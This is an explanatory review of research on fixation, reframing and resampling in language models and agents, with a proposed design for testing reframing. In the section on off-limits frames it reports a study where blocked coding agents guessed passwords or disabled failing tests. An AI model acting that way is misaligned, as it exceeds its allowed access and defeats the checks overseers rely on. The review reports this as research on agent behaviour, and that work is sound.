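Explicit corrections had a similar weakness. Ding gave nine models statements such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." In eight of them, the odds of Thursday over Monday were still about two to ten times as high as in a comparison text where only a dinner had been on Thursday. This fits the finding in *Contextual Drag* that a failed draft can influence a model's next answer even when it is labeled as wrong. A model that writes "that was a mistake" and takes a new approach may still be partly influenced by the old one.

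Ding's experiments involve sentence structure and simple facts, not problem solving, and the models have at most 70 billion parameters. Patching also requires access to a model's internal values, which outside testers don't have for most leading models. To adapt the method to a puzzle, a researcher could find traces in which a model announces a new approach, replace the internal values for the old approach, and see whether the next steps change. If they do, the old approach was still having an effect.

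The study also shows that a model's answer to a direct question is a poor guide to whether an abandoned interpretation still influences what it writes. After the sentence about the deer, models often answered yes when asked whether the man had hunted it. Ding found no relationship between how often a sentence produced this mistake and how large a residue it left.

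## Does a new statement of the problem help more than further attempts?

When a model fails on a problem, it can try again, or someone can reword the problem. If the model solves the reworded problem but keeps failing on the original, it was able to carry out the solution, and the original wording prevented it from doing so. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in mathematics, logic and programming in *Same Task, Different Statement*.

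### What a rewrite may change

Zhang and colleagues call a rewrite legal if it meets four conditions. It must keep every fact, quantity and assumption needed to understand the task. It must keep the goal and the constraints, without adding any. It must leave the correct answers and the required answer format unchanged. The writer must work from the problem alone, without the answer, and may not insert intermediate results that require some solving.

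They tested three kinds of rewrite:

- *Decomposition* lists intermediate goals without giving their results.
- *Typed reformulation* presents the task as a different kind of reasoning, such as verification or planning.
- *Concept reduction* strips away surface detail. The lightest level removes only the story, the next spells out the quantities and relations, and the heaviest comes close to symbols.

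One programming task, for example, asks for code that adds a tuple (a fixed sequence of values) to a list. GPT-4o-mini's code changed the existing list and failed the test. After a typed reformulation asked what the list should look like afterwards, the model's code returned a new list and passed. This could count as a change of frame, from carrying out a command to producing a result, but the reformulation may only have clarified what the test required, since an instruction to add something to a list doesn't specify whether to return a new one.

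A language model wrote the rewrites, and GPT-4o and human auditors checked them. Two people independently judged 240 approved rewrites and agreed on 95% of them. Eight models then made one attempt at each version of 1,064 problems from eight benchmarks, using the same prompt throughout.

### Six versions against six attempts

The models solved between 42.5% and 63.6% of the problems as originally stated. (The paper's text gives the lowest score as 43.7%, but its table lists 42.5% for Llama 3.1-8B.) When Zhang and colleagues counted a problem as solved if the original or any rewrite led to a correct answer, the scores rose to between 80.0% and 86.4%.

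Those are best-of-many scores, like pass@k. No model could reach them in practice, because picking the best version afterwards requires knowing the answer. With one decomposition, three levels of concept reduction and at least one typed reformulation, a problem normally gets six or more attempts. Some of those would succeed even if the rewrites did nothing. Six random guesses on a four-option multiple-choice question include the right answer 82% of the time.

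The rewrites therefore have to beat the resampling baseline, which Zhang and colleagues measured for GPT-4o-mini only.

| What GPT-4o-mini received | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| The original, one attempt | 43.7% |
| The original, three attempts | 50.3% |
| The original, six attempts | 54.8% |
| The original and five free paraphrases | 60.3% |
| The original and a fixed set of legal rewrites | 76.0% |

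Making six attempts at the original statement accounts for 11 of the 32 points between the first row and the last. Varying the words without a plan adds another five or six. Neither more attempts nor more variety explains the remaining gain of almost 16 points, about half of the total. This is the study's best evidence that how a problem is framed matters in itself.

However, the baseline may be too low. The main experiment ran at temperature zero, and Zhang and colleagues don't give another setting for the extra attempts. At a low temperature, those attempts would mostly repeat one another.

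GPT-4o-mini may also be an unusually favourable case. Each problem has only one decomposition, so the score for decompositions can be compared directly with a single attempt at the original. GPT-4o-mini rose from 43.7% to 63.0%, a higher score than it reached with six attempts at the original. The other seven models gained only 2.4 points on average, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 2.7. GPT-4o-mini's starting score also looks low, because on a second set of 1,064 problems it solved 58.5% of the originals, almost 15 points more than on the first set, while the other models improved by four or five points on average. It is unknown how much of the other models' rise to over 80% could be matched by extra attempts at the original problems.

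### Choosing a rewrite before seeing the answer

The same kind of rewrite can help with some problems and hurt with others. Typed reformulation lowered accuracy by about 24 points on search and classification problems, even when the models got credit for the best of several rewrites. In one case, GPT-4o-mini correctly answered a question about how a typical person would judge the cause of an event at work, but failed after a rewrite turned the question into an evaluation of policy.

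Zhang and colleagues used the second set of problems to test whether a system can choose in advance which rewrite, if any, will help. GPT-4o read each problem and either left it unchanged or picked one of three kinds of rewrite. In the "blind" version, it was told only what the three kinds were. In the "active" version, it was also given a table showing which kind had worked best for each type of problem in the first set.

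The active version rewrote 199 of the 1,064 problems, and accuracy on those rose by 11.0 percentage points. The blind version rewrote 208, and accuracy on those fell by 5.6 points. Choosing rewrites at random, in the same proportions as the active version, raised accuracy by 0.8 points. Each problem got only one attempt, so the active version's gain can't have come from picking the best of several results.

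Across all 1,064 problems, though, that gain shrinks to about two points, from 61.7% to 63.8%. Much of the gain comes from the two Llama models, which improved by 31 and 17 points on the rewritten problems, while GPT-5-mini improved by two.

The figures for blind rewriting are not quite consistent. Llama 3.1-8B's score supposedly fell by one point on the one-fifth of problems that were rewritten but by almost seven points on the whole set, even though the other problems kept their original wording. A loss is plausible, but the exact figure of 5.6 points is doubtful.

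Two points is very little compared with the 27.6 points the models gained on average when the best version was picked afterwards. Part of the difference comes from having many attempts, and the rest comes from the difficulty of knowing which frame a problem needs.

### Using a frame and finding one

A model may be able to solve a problem after it has been reframed but be unable to reframe it itself. The best-of-many scores measure only the first ability, because another model did the reframing. A decomposition in particular is a kind of plan, and making that plan can be most of the work of solving the problem.

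The rewrites also came before any attempt, so the study can't show whether failing at a problem leads a model to try to reframe it. A prompt that only asks the model to reconsider, like the one that raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy in mathematics, comes closer to testing this, because the model has to come up with any new framing itself.

Psychologists found a similar gap in people. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) used Duncker's problem of a doctor who must destroy a tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some participants had first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by splitting up an army and sending the parts along different roads. They tended to find the matching solution when given a hint to use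 the story, but only about a fifth found it without the hint.

In *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, Bauernschmidt repeated the experiment and found that people who read the story but got no hint did no better than people who had never read it. They had what they needed in memory but apparently didn't connect it to the problem. An experimenter who had tested only the group with the hint would have concluded that people transfer solutions easily.

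Misleading hints lower people's success rates, according to *Tracing Cognitive Processes in Insight Problem Solving*, much as typed reformulation lowered them on the wrong kind of problem. Even a good hint doesn't always lead to a solution. In *Insight into the ten-penny problem*, a study of a puzzle about arranging coins, hints helped people drop unnecessary constraints, but whether they solved the puzzle depended mainly on how much they varied their later attempts.

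### Lessons that a model writes for itself

An agent that wrote its own hints after failing would be doing some of the reframing itself. Nasvytis, Han and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *CORE* and tested it on four tasks, including the matchstick puzzles that Nasvytis and Fan gave to people. The model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, keeps the same weights throughout. The system stores what it learns as short written lessons, which the researchers call insights.

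When the model fails a training problem, the system looks up a successful attempt at the same problem or a similar one. The model compares the two attempts and proposes a few lessons that might explain the difference. It then retries the failed problem once with each lesson in its context, and the system keeps the lessons that led to a correct answer.

A single retry is a weak test. If the model solves a problem 30% of the time anyway, a useless lesson has a 30% chance of getting into the store. But the system goes on scoring lessons each time it uses them, and the score takes the model's usual success rate into account:

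U = r − b

Here *r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *b* is the model's success rate on that problem without lessons, estimated at first from ten fresh attempts. If *b* is 0.3, a success counts as +0.7 and a failure as −0.3. With a useless lesson, the model still succeeds 30% of the time, so the lesson's average score tends towards 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0. A lesson therefore has to help more than a fresh attempt at the same problem to earn a positive average. One remaining flaw is that the model receives up to 25 lessons at once and all of them get the same credit.

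Nasvytis and colleagues then froze the store and tested the model on 100 new puzzles. They compared CORE with four other methods that learn from the same training problems. GEPA improves the wording of the prompt. Episodic RAG adds one successful and one failed past attempt to the context, MemRL uses summaries of past attempts, and GRPO changes the model's weights. The table shows accuracy on the new matchstick puzzles, averaged over three training runs.

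| Method | 5 training problems | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 68.1% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GRPO | 63.0% | 63.7% | 59.0% |
| GEPA | 68.7% | 69.3% | 77.0% |
| Episodic RAG | 70.3% | 62.7% | 64.0% |
| MemRL | 70.0% | 64.7% | 70.3% |
| CORE | 87.3% | 90.7% | 87.0% |

Extra attempts at the test puzzles can't explain CORE's lead, since the system stops reflecting and retrying before the test. Training did involve about 2,000 attempts, even with only five problems, but the other methods had at least as many. GRPO usually needs far more, and Nasvytis and colleagues warn against treating its result here as a fair trial of full-scale GRPO training.

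Whole past attempts helped little and sometimes seemed to do harm, which fits the finding in *Contextual Drag* that a failed draft can make the next answer resemble it. A lesson can convey what a failure revealed without including the failed text. Failures were apparently worth learning from, too. Averaged over the four tasks, accuracy rose by 26.8 points when the model compared a failure with a success, 23.4 when it looked only at a failure, and 20.3 when it looked only at a success.

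### A new frame or a recipe?

CORE's transfer test succeeded, but the model may have transferred something narrower than a frame. Nasvytis and colleagues print one high-scoring matchstick lesson, which is to turn a minus sign into a second equals sign so that the equation becomes a chain of three equal terms. This is the trick behind VI = VI = VI, the type of puzzle people found hardest.

To discover this trick, a person has to give up the assumption that an equation has only one equals sign, whereas a model that reads the lesson only has to follow it. The lesson gives the move itself, as the formula B − A − 2C did for Luchins's participants, so a model could apply it without recognising that signs in general can change.

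One such recipe could explain much of the improvement. If the five types of puzzle are equally common in the test, a lesson that took the model from never solving one type to always solving it would add 20 points, and the whole gain with ten training problems was 22.6 points. CORE also stored lessons about checking an answer against the rules, which can raise accuracy without changing how the model frames the problem or the method it uses.

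Öllinger and colleagues separated the two possibilities in people by testing participants on a sign change they had not practised. The equivalent test for CORE would leave one type of puzzle out of the training and check whether lessons from the others help with it. Nasvytis and colleagues report only overall accuracy on the kinds of puzzles the model trained on. Their result is good evidence that a model can turn its failures into reusable advice, but it does not show whether the advice ever amounts to a frame.

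The size of the gain may also depend on the details of the system. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) used the same puzzle generator and model as CORE with a related method, in which one model acts and another turns its successes and failures into stored skills. With 60 training problems, accuracy on 100 new matchstick puzzles rose only from 73.7% to 78.7%. CORE gained four times as much, but the methods differ in too many ways to say why.

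### Attempts with and without the right advice

Chandra and colleagues' main experiments come closer to comparing a new frame with further attempts. They use simulated physics puzzles that an agent can experiment with. In one, called Catapult, the agent chooses where to drop a red ball so that it tips a lever and throws a green ball at a target. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first built a store of skills on about 50 practice layouts. The researchers then tested it on 50 new layouts, with and without the skills.

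| Skills in context | What the agent could do | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| No | Make one placement | 0% |
| No | Experiment in the simulator for up to 25 turns | 11% |
| Yes | Make one placement | 16% |
| Yes | Reason for 24 turns, then make one placement | 42% |
| Yes | Make up to 25 placements, learning only whether each worked | 90% |
| Yes | Experiment in the simulator for up to 25 turns | 86% |

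The agent made little progress with either repeated experiments or the skills alone, but it solved most of the puzzles with both. This fits the two-frame example, in which extra attempts help only in the productive frame. The rows for agents with skills come from single runs, so the difference between 90% and 86% is not meaningful.

The skills here are also partly recipes. One has the agent start with the ball at a horizontal position of about 0.3 and a height of about −0.5, which narrows the search to a small region. An agent that made 25 random placements near that point might also do well, but Chandra and colleagues didn't test one.

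Another of their experiments removes the coordinates. A model read the skills from three easier puzzles and a description of Catapult, then wrote new skills for Catapult without seeing any attempts at it. Claude solved 44% of the layouts with these skills, compared with 11% without skills. The new skills can't be recipes from earlier Catapult runs, but the model may have worked out some of the advice from the description and its general knowledge of levers. Having the model write skills from the description alone would show how much the easier puzzles contributed.

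Wrong advice was sometimes worse than none. On one puzzle, the small model Qwen2.5-7B solved 77% of layouts with the right skills, 63% with no skills, and 28% with well-written skills from a different puzzle. Chandra and colleagues suggest that the agent commits to a strategy that doesn't apply and spends its turns refining it, which would mean that the advice caused the fixation it was supposed to prevent.

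Newer models may depend less on such help. On a puzzle called Pass the Parcel, GPT-6 Astra solved 56% by experimenting without skills and 76% with them, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 20% without skills and 96% with them.

### Prompts that ask for unusual ideas

A general instruction that could break fixation would be simpler to use, because no one would need to know the right frame. *IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 prompts on five models, including GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast. Two were plain controls, and most of the others followed methods that designers use, such as brainstorming and TRIZ, a procedure for solving engineering problems. Four were written specifically for language models, including one that just adds "Let's think outside the box" and asks for ideas outside the conventional categories.

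The models listed ideas for 81 design tasks, such as an irrigation system or a way to buy train tickets online. A program converted each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning. An idea's *novelty* was its distance from the closest idea the model had produced with the control prompts, and its *rarity* was its distance from the closest other idea under any of the prompts. Both run from 0 to 1.

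The two control prompts averaged 0.47 for novelty and 0.24 for rarity. The best of the four prompts written for models reached 0.53 and 0.29. One version of TRIZ scored slightly higher on novelty, at 0.54, but produced only about nine ideas per list, compared with 24. Carichon and colleagues conclude that short, explicit requests for unusual ideas tend to work better than elaborate methods, though they call the gains moderate. Different models still gave similar ideas, many of them digital products.

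The novelty score somewhat favours the other prompts because ideas from a control prompt will resemble the control ideas used for comparison. Rarity, the fairer measure, also improved.

Even so, these scores are little evidence of whether the prompts would help a model that is stuck. No idea in the experiment can fail, so the model never gets stuck or receives evidence that its first approach was wrong. *Does Thinking in Opposites in Order to Think Differently Improve Creativity?* describes a similar difference between tasks in people. On open-ended tasks, they tend to explore first and then build on what they find. On problems with one correct solution, they usually start by working within the given constraints, get blocked, and only then look for another way to represent the problem.

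A model can become fixated while generating ideas. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model listing fitness products that starts with a progress-tracking device and keeps returning to progress tracking. One remedy is to have the model write short titles first, revise them until they differ, and only then expand them. However, the fixation in this example comes from an early idea rather than a failed method.

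The scores also measure distance from the model's usual ideas, not success, so a model that follows an instruction to be "wild" or "absurd" will score higher whether or not its ideas are any good. In the candle problem, hanging the candle from a balloon would be more unusual than standing it on the box, but it wouldn't solve the problem. To show that such a prompt helps a model reframe, a researcher would have to test it on problems with checkable answers and compare its success rate with that of a neutral prompt over the same number of attempts.

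## How should a test of reframing in agents be built?

The proposed design below combines parts of published experiments, but it is untested as a whole, and the task used throughout is invented.

### A bug that isn't in the code

A shop's billing program fails a test. An order of $100 should come to $108.50 with tax, but the program gives $105.80. The function that calculates the total is correct, but it reads tax rates from a data file, where someone typed 5.8% instead of 8.5%. The error message names the function, and the project's history shows that someone changed its rounding last week. A tax notice elsewhere in the project gives the right rate.

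In the misleading frame, the function calculates wrongly and the agent has to rewrite it. In the productive frame, the function reads a wrong number, so the agent's permitted moves include checking and correcting the data.

In *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), a test on bugs in software that runs across several computers, agents often kept developing their first plausible explanation when the bug had a different cause. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) restarted coding agents from many points in 47 failed runs to find where their chance of success fell most. In 35 of the runs, the largest drop came at or before the agent's first edit, while it was still exploring.

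A program would generate many tasks of this kind, with different businesses, files and data errors. For each task, it would confirm that correcting the data passes all the tests and that various rewrites of the function fail. An agent could still type 8.5% directly into the function, so a hidden test would also run a second program that reads the same data file. Current agents would probably solve the small version immediately, but the generator could make the tasks harder by adding discounts, currencies and more files.

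Before any run, the tester writes down which actions belong to which frame. An agent enters the productive frame when it compares a tax rate with the notice or edits the rates, and a program can detect both in the record of actions. Opening the data file doesn't count, because agents open many files while exploring.

The rules must also say which new frames are off limits. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) blocked otherwise solvable coding tasks, for example by making the source files read-only, so that agents needed outside help to make progress. Agents collected enough evidence to know this in 98.6% of runs, but in 33.5% of runs they continued until they hit a limit. Some changed their approach by guessing passwords or disabling the failing test, when they should have stopped and asked for help. A test of reframing therefore needs a productive frame that the agent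 is allowed to use.

### An inducing history or a neutral one

Before the billing task, each agent repairs five other programs in the same session. It is assigned at random to one of two sets of programs. In the inducing set, the fault is always in the function named in the error message. In the neutral set, the faults have varied sources, such as a missing library or a wrong file path, but are never in the data. Both sets use about the same amount of text.

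The equal length matters because any extra text can hurt performance. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) inserted turns into an agent's record of a simulated household task without changing the household or the number of actions left. Three failed turns inserted a quarter of the way through lowered the success rate by 8.2 percentage points. Three neutral turns of the same length lowered it by 5.6 points, so only the difference of 2.6 points is evidence that the failures themselves do harm.

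### The success rate of fresh attempts

Next, the tester runs the agent about 20 times on each problem with nothing else in its context. The tester records how often these fresh attempts enter the productive frame and how often they repair the program, and uses these rates as the resampling baseline for that problem.

Problems that the agent always or never solves are of little use. Shen and colleagues ran an agent eight times on each of 150 software tasks. It solved 77 every time and never solved 28, and only 21 had between two and six successes. Strategy switching can also hit a ceiling. In Xiao and Yu's *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), most models switched to a productive search strategy in every run that had no misleading history. Such a test can reveal fixation if a misleading history lowers that rate, but it can't reveal reframing, because no history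 could raise the rate above 100%.

A short pilot can identify problems of medium difficulty, but the tester should then estimate the baseline from new runs. Some problems will have seemed medium-difficulty only by chance, so reusing the pilot results would bias the baseline.

### Three copies of a stuck run

An agent counts as stuck on the billing task once it has failed the test three times in a row after editing only the function. A program applies this rule during the run, so nobody picks the moment after seeing how the run ended. It then saves the run and makes three copies:

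- The full-history copy keeps the whole context.
- The summary copy gets a list of the edits and test results, without any diagnosis. Unrelated text brings it to the same length as the full history.
- The clean copy gets only the original task.

All three copies start with the original project files and a sentence saying so. Otherwise the clean copy would inherit a program damaged by edits it has no record of. Restoring the files made a large difference in *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a system that returns a stuck agent to an earlier point in its run with notes on what went wrong. It solved 87.8% of tasks when it restored both the files and the context, 65.9% when it restored only the files, and 43.9% when it restored only the context.

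The tester then runs each copy several times, allowing the same number of new tokens each time. The clean copy must use some of its tokens to reread files, which is a real disadvantage of starting again. The full-history and summary copies use more compute per step because the model processes a longer context, so the tester should also compare results at equal total compute.

The summary copy is an imperfect control. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), agents about to finish a task ended the run in 66.6% of samples when given the full history, but in 44.6% when given a short summary. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) notes that a summary can contain the right facts and still not show which ideas are unconfirmed. A fixed template for the summary at least prevents a summarising model from adding its own diagnosis.

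Copies can also differ from the original run without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), using a simulated environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. Copies restored from the same saved state agreed with one another in all 24 cases. They differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state left out the position in the random number sequence, and saving that too removed the differences. A tester should therefore compare an unedited copy with the original run, not just with other copies. Companies that host models often can't reproduce a run exactly, so testers using those models have to compare success rates over many runs.

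### A frame hint and an irrelevant hint

Half of the continuations of each copy receive a frame hint: "A program can be correct and still give a wrong result because of what it reads." The other half receive an irrelevant hint of the same length: "A program can be correct and still be hard to maintain because of how it looks." The irrelevant hint lets the tester check whether the frame hint's content helped or whether any interruption would have. *GameXpert-Bench* (2026) lacks this control. It compares coding agents that are told what is wrong in a game to agents that have to find out, and reports a drop of 7.6 points for Claude Opus 5.

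A hint such as "check the tax rates" would give away the answer, and an agent that succeeds after such a hint may only be following it. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), three models answered 99% to 100% of medical questions correctly when a hint named the right answer, but they also followed hints to a wrong answer 74% to 85% of the time.

The tester can give another model the frame hint and a list of the project's files, without the failing test, and see whether it picks the faulty file more often than it does with the irrelevant hint. The tester can also use the frame hint on decoy tasks, where the function really is wrong and the data is correct. An agent that treats the hint as a possibility will check the data and then repair the function, while one that simply follows the hint will change the data.

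A hint that doesn't help is harder to interpret than one that does, because the hint itself may have caused a weak model to fail. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) gave models a structure to follow in their reasoning. The strongest models gained 9.7 points on loosely defined problems, while weaker models lost accuracy.

### The transfer test

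In the last task, a delivery program predicts wrong arrival dates because its calendar is missing a holiday. The fault is again in the data, but the agent has to add an entry instead of correcting one.

The tester takes one recorded solution of the billing task and adds it to the context of half the stuck runs, chosen at random. The other half get an equally long record of unrelated work. The runs are assigned at random because testing only agents that solved the billing task would favour those that were better or luckier to begin with. If the solution helps with the calendar task, the agent has learned something it can reuse. The tester then uses a decoy task with faulty code to check whether the agent has only learned to edit data files.

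### What each pattern of results supports

| Explanation | Full-history copy compared with clean copy | Frame hint compared with irrelevant hint | Transfer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Enters the productive frame equally often | Helps both copies about equally | Says little, since an agent can reuse a lucky find |
| Fixation | Enters it less often | Helps the full-history copy more | A recorded solution may free the agent |
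| Reframing | Enters it more often and repairs more programs | Helps the full-history copy less, as it is often there already | Better on the calendar, without needless data edits on the decoy |
| Lack of knowledge | Both copies rarely repair the program | Both enter the frame more often but still can't make the repair | Little gain |
| Failure to endorse a correct idea | Finds the wrong rate but submits a different repair | Little gain, as the agent already has the idea | Finds the missing day but may drop it again |

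The summary copy helps explain a difference between the clean and full-history copies. Suppose clean copies enter the productive frame in 30% of continuations, full-history copies in 12% and summary copies in 28%. Then something in the full text of the failed attempts is making the agent less likely to enter that frame. If the full-history and summary copies both reach 50% instead, a plain list of what failed is enough to redirect the agent. That meets the working definition of reframing, although the agent may only be crossing off options.

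A tester who looks only at final answers can easily confuse failure to endorse with fixation. In one of Xiao and Yu's experiments, the user suggested a wrong answer and the agent could search for documents that contradicted it. MiniMax M2.5 opened at least one such document in 135 runs and still gave the suggested answer in about 45% of those runs.

An agent can also escape an impasse without changing its frame. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) describes the model Gemma getting stuck on programs in the language OCaml. In 60% of its escapes, it fixed a specific bug. On one task it was stuck for 14 turns, then identified the language error and passed with the same algorithm it had used throughout. In the billing task, such a fix can't be mistaken for reframing because no repair to the function can succeed.

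### Judges, missing runs and helpful software

A program assigns most of the labels, but someone has to read the trace to see, for example, why an agent rejected the right rate. A reader who knows that a run succeeded will tend to find an insight in it. Language models that act as judges can be swayed in a similar way. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge checked a database transfer and confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but failed the run because a note falsely said that an expert had found fault with it. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), neither a warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the influence of an earlier score in the case tested. Telling a judge to ignore the outcome is therefore not enough, so the tester should cut the transcript before the outcome and hide which group the run belongs to.

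Testers should also give judges ordinary runs to label. In *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), a judge that saw only the user's request and the agent's final reply flagged 34% to 76% of runs with faults that had left the reply unchanged, so it can't have detected those faults. Testers can correct for this by subtracting the rate at which the judge flags matching runs without the fault. In a test of reframing, they would mix in runs where the agent never left the function and measure how often the judge reports a new frame in them.

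The analysis has to include every copied run, even those that crash or never finish. Missing runs can make a comparison inconclusive. Claude Fable 5 failed to respond in so many of Xiao and Yu's runs that they couldn't tell even the direction of one effect.

The software around the model may supply the new approach. In *Failure Recovery via Belief Updates and World Modeling for Long-Horizon Agents*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that proposes possible repairs, ranks them and tells the agent which to try next, so a change of frame there should be credited to the whole system. In *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, Yang, Liu and Sun (2026) sent coding agents reminders when they seemed to be persisting with an unproductive strategy. The agents made a substantive change after 61.6% to 90.9% of the justified reminders, but repaired about as many programs as without them. A test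 of the model should use a plain loop without such prompts, though a test of a whole product can leave them on in every copy.

A test that compares agents with people should give both the same files, commands, feedback and limits, and use a separate group of people for the clean start. Even then, raw scores are hard to compare, because an hour of a person's work and a million tokens from a model have no common unit. It is safer to compare how much the inducing history changes people's and agents' use of the productive frame.

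### How many problems the test needs

Suppose clean copies repair 56% of the programs and full-history copies 66%. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level. If each group works on different problems, the number needed per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.56 × 0.44 + 0.66 × 0.34) / 0.10² ≈ 370

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. The two groups together need 740 problems.

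Pairing reduces this number. When both copies work on the same problem, its difficulty affects both and largely cancels out of the difference. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) provides a sample-size formula for paired comparisons with repeated runs. With *K* runs per copy, it becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ω² + (σ₁² + σ₂²) / K] / 0.10²

Here ω² is the variance, from problem to problem, in how much the full history truly helps. The σ² terms are the average variance between runs of the same copy on the same problem. With invented but plausible values of 0.02 for ω² and 0.35 for σ₁² + σ₂², the test needs the following:

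| Runs per copy | Problems | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 291 | 582 |
| 5 | 71 | 710 |
| 20 | 30 | 1,200 |

Running each problem more times can let the test use fewer problems. Even with unlimited runs, though, it would need 16, because repeating the same problems can't show how the effect varies across untried ones.

For the same reason, ten runs on each of 37 problems are not 370 independent cases. If results on the same problem have a correlation of 0.25, the variance of the average is 1 + 9 × 0.25 = 3.25 times what it would be with independent runs, so the 370 runs are equivalent to about 114 independent ones. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports factors from 2.4 to 12.4 for 13 runs per task. At a factor of 12.4, 13 runs provide little more information than one. When calculating margins of error, the tester should therefore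 resample whole problems with all their runs, as the software described in *evalci* (2026) does.

These figures cover one comparison. Splitting the runs between two hints, or comparing the effect of a hint across copies, requires more runs. The tester should name the main comparison in advance, and the best choice is to compare how often full-history copies and clean copies enter the productive frame.

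### Published evaluations that come close

Few studies continue an agent from a saved point. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language model coders review 41 papers on why agents fail. One coder found one paper that restored a working state partway through a run and continued the same agent, and the other found three.

Xiao and Yu's study is the closest to the proposed design. They built small collections of invented documents in which one trail leads to the answer and another is a dead end. Agents started with no history, ten recorded steps along the dead end, or ten neutral steps of nearly the same length. Xiao and Yu counted a switch when a search returned mostly documents from the productive trail, so they didn't need a judge. Qwen3-Next switched in 100% of runs with no history, 87% with the neutral history and 23.5% with the dead-end history. Seven of the other eight models also switched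 less often after the dead end than after the neutral history, by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points.

Zhuang and colleagues copied 50 runs in which agents were actually stuck and continued each with and without the option of returning to an earlier point. The agents recovered in 30% of cases with the option and 8% without it. Both versions received a prompt asking for a different approach, and neither had a token limit, so the gain could have come from restored files, useful notes or extra work as well as from a new way of framing the problem.

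Shen and colleagues compared continuing an attempt with starting again on the remaining budget. At points where their estimates favoured a restart, new attempts succeeded 39% of the time, against an estimated 26% for continuing.

| Evaluation | Steps it includes | Steps it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and Yu | Known misleading and productive routes, matched neutral history, switches scored by program | Copies of the agent's own stuck runs, frame hint with a control, transfer test |
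| Shen and colleagues | Fresh success rate for each task, continuations and clean starts with the same remaining steps | Known frames, neutral summary, hints, transfer test |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Paired copies of stuck runs with identical files and context | Frame labels, equal token cost, irrelevant hint, transfer test |
| Wang and colleagues | Same state and remaining actions, failed turns against neutral turns of equal length | Known frames, hints, transfer test |

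## What would the results mean for forecasts of AI capability?

Forecasters use agents' past successes to predict how agents will do on harder problems. How far they can extend these predictions depends partly on whether the agents succeeded by reframing the problem or by trying again, because the resources each approach needs grow at different rates as problems get harder.

### The price of success by trying again

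If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the number of attempts that gives a 90% chance of at least one success is

k = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − p)

When *p* is small, this is about 2.3/p, so a tenth of the success rate means about ten times as many attempts. The table compares this number of attempts with the number the reframing solver needs in the two-frame example. After each failure in the wrong frame, that solver moves to the productive frame with probability 0.15, and it succeeds on 80% of its attempts there.

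| Success rate of a fresh attempt | Fresh attempts needed | Attempts the reframing solver needs |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 57 | 16 |
| 1% | 230 | 16 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 16 |

The last column stays at 16 only because the example keeps the 15% fixed, however rare the productive frame is. A rarer frame is probably harder to reach after a failure too. If a failure only tripled the chance of finding it, as in the first row (from 5% to 15%), the solver in the last row would need about 610 attempts. That is still a large reduction, but the number of attempts would again grow with difficulty. A forecaster would need to know how much failures help as problems get harder, and nobody seems to have measured this.

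Resampling also needs a way to recognise the right answer. A proof checker or a thorough set of tests does this with little effort. Suppose, though, that a checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones. If 4% of attempts are right, about 81% of the accepted answers are right. If 0.1% are right, only about 9% of the accepted answers are, because a thousand attempts produce one right answer and about ten wrong ones that pass. More attempts don't help, since they add right and wrong answers in the same proportion. For a solver already in the productive frame, over 99% of accepted answers would be right, so reframing would matter most where answers are hard to check.

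Being able to check each step also matters in long projects. Suppose a project has three steps and each attempt at a step succeeds 4% of the time. If someone can check every step before going on, 83 attempts per step, or 249 in all, give a 90% chance of finishing. If they can check only the finished project, all three steps have to succeed in the same try, which happens once in 15,625 tries on average. They would then need about 36,000 tries at the whole project for a 90% chance of finishing.

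### Does training add solvable problems?

Developers can improve fresh attempts through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful outputs more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more likely to find solutions it could already produce.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models (the versions before training) overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts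 than its trained version did.

An invented example shows how training can have both effects. A base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero. Average accuracy with a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only one.

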